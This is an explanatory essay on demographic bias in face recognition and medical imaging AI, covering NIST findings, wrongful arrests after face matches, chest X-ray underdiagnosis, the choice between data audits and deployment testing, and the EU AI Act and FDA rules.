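Face recognition programs don't inevitably have different error rates for different groups. In 2019, NIST found false positive rates that differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. But the think tank ITIF pointed out in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that NIST had also found some highly accurate programs whose differences in searches were too small to detect.

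Training data may explain part of the difference. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, gaps in false positives can arise when a group has too few images in the training set. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that some programs developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and White faces, which may reflect their training data, but it didn't test why. NIST evaluates programs without access to their inner workings or training images. Outsiders therefore can't compare an audit of a commercial program's training set with that program's error rates. That comparison is needed to test whether audit findings predict harm.

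NIST's examples also show that the same error can hurt or help. A casino may offer free hospitality to a visitor it mistakes for a big spender, while a shop may throw out a customer it mistakes for a known thief. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a system meant to spot thieves, which generated thousands of false matches according to the Federal Trade Commission. In 2023 the commission banned the company for five years from using facial surveillance.

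In police investigations, a face recognition program usually lists the closest faces in the gallery, whatever their scores, and an officer reviews them. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, everyone on the list is innocent. This is true even if the program has equal error rates for every group, though a program that confuses members of one group more often would probably produce more convincing lookalikes for that group.

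In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), his lawsuit alleges that the department's policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes officers in Florida who treated candidates from a search as sufficient grounds for arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

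These arrests are strong evidence that face recognition errors hurt people, but much weaker evidence about datasets, because an arrest doesn't show whether training images, a poor photograph or an ordinary resemblance led the program to confuse two faces. In each case, an officer could have prevented the harm by checking where the suspect had been.

### Two cases where the counts mislead

The groups with the fewest images don't always get the worst results. In MIMIC-CXR, Asian patients have 3.2% of the images, Hispanic patients 6.4% and Black patients 18.6%, yet the model underdiagnosed Asian patients less often than the other two groups. An auditor who only counted images would have worried most about Asian patients of the three. Black patients were among those the model underdiagnosed more, even though their share of the images is larger than their share of the US population.

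This case is the clearest example of a skew that seems to have done little damage, but it doesn't prove the model is safe, because the model was never used on patients. Evidence from commercial tools is thinner. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* tested a breast cancer tool on 202 patients and found no significant difference by age, race and ethnicity, or breast density. With so few patients, the study could easily miss a serious gap. For example, if the tool found 18 of 20 cancers in one group and 14 of 20 in another, the 20-point difference would not be statistically significant.

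A nearly balanced image count does not rule out harm. Women appear in 47.8% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, but the model underdiagnosed women more than men. A shortage of images does not seem to explain this, because women appear in only 43.5% of the images in the NIH collection, and the model underdiagnosed men more there.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the disparities probably come from the data, and mention two possible sources that counting patients can't detect. Doctors already underdiagnose women for some conditions, and the software that extracts labels from doctors' reports may work less well for some patients. The NIH collection also comes from a research hospital that admits only people with illnesses under study there, and it uses different labels. An auditor would be more likely to find the fault by comparing a sample of labels with fresh readings by several radiologists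 than by counting patients.

### Where an audit should start

Some researchers favour checking the data first because many models depend on the same few collections. Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026), in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, examined 45 public collections of abdominal scans and found that 51% of the cases were reused from other collections. Three quarters of the scans came from North America and Europe. Because so much data is reused, one early check could warn the builders of many models, and it costs little compared with training a model or running a hospital trial. G-AUDIT, which ranks possible shortcuts for later tests, is based on the same reasoning.

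A dataset's bias rating doesn't predict whether using it will harm people. Danaei and colleagues rated 16 of the 22 larger collections as high risk for racial bias, based only on the published documentation. Their criteria give that rating to a collection from one hospital in an ethnically uniform area, even though it might be a good choice for building a model to use in that hospital. The raters also agreed much more on some kinds of bias than others. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement like kappa, was 0.82 for selection bias but only 0.20 for bias from the period when the scans were made.

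Some argue that audits should start from how a system is used, because many faults arise after the data is collected. Parkar and colleagues want radiology departments to audit the AI tools they use clinically. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues that tuberculosis and silicosis detectors built abroad have limits when used on former miners in southern Africa, partly because models do worse when patients, diseases or equipment differ from those in the training data.

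In a 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, 38% of the reported instances of bias concerned who was in the data, 19% concerned labels, and 43% concerned the model's design, deployment or evaluation. An audit limited to the data would therefore miss a large part of the bias that researchers have reported. These figures are only a rough guide to what each approach could catch, because researchers find more bias where they look more often. They are also shares of reports, not of harm.

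It is better to start with how the classifier will be used, because this takes even less work than a data check. In an afternoon, the hospital can ask who will pass through the door, what happens when the classifier is wrong, and whether porters and cleaners also need to get in. The auditor can use the answers to decide which groups to count and which labels to check. Without them, the auditor can find many skews but can't rank them by likely harm. The people at risk may be neither customers nor users of the system, like the man who was wrongly arrested, so somebody has to seek them out.

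A data check should come before training, when replacing images is cheapest. The final test has to measure errors for each group in the setting where people will use the model. If the budget covers only one of these steps for a system that makes medical or police decisions, it should go to the final test, because that test can reveal a fault whatever its cause.

### What the law assumes

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to audit their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. High-risk systems include many medical devices and some uses of face recognition.

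This wording works only if whoever examines the data can foresee the harm. The chest X-ray results show how hard that is, since a provider could balance the sexes almost perfectly and still sell a model that misses more disease in women. But Article 10 also requires the data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and to take account of the people and setting the system is meant for. A provider can't meet that standard without first deciding where the system will operate and on whom. Separate duties on risk management, accuracy and monitoring after sale cover some of what a data check can't.

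To look for racial bias, a provider may need data on people's race, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows an exception where processing this data is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias in a high-risk system. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other companies, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

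Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as face recognition, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. It would also let providers and users of other AI systems, not just providers of high-risk ones, process sensitive data to find bias. Parliament and the member states can change the proposal, so the binding dates and conditions will be those published in the EU's Official Journal.

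The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on recommendations. Principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 call for datasets that represent the intended patients and for test data that is independent of the training data. Draft guidance from January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe their training data in their applications, explain how well it represents those patients, and report performance by subgroup. FDA guidance isn't binding. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that, in a review covering about a decade, fewer than 30% of authorised devices had disclosed the demographics of their training data. Walston and colleagues warn that neither FDA authorisation nor the European CE mark shows that a product is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

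A court can instead restrict how police use a match. ID Tech reports that in November 2026 the federal judge in the Kentucky case ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated match, and refused to dismiss the suit against the detective. That rule protects people whether the error came from skewed training images or a blurred photograph, but only if police follow it, and a lawsuit comes after the arrest.
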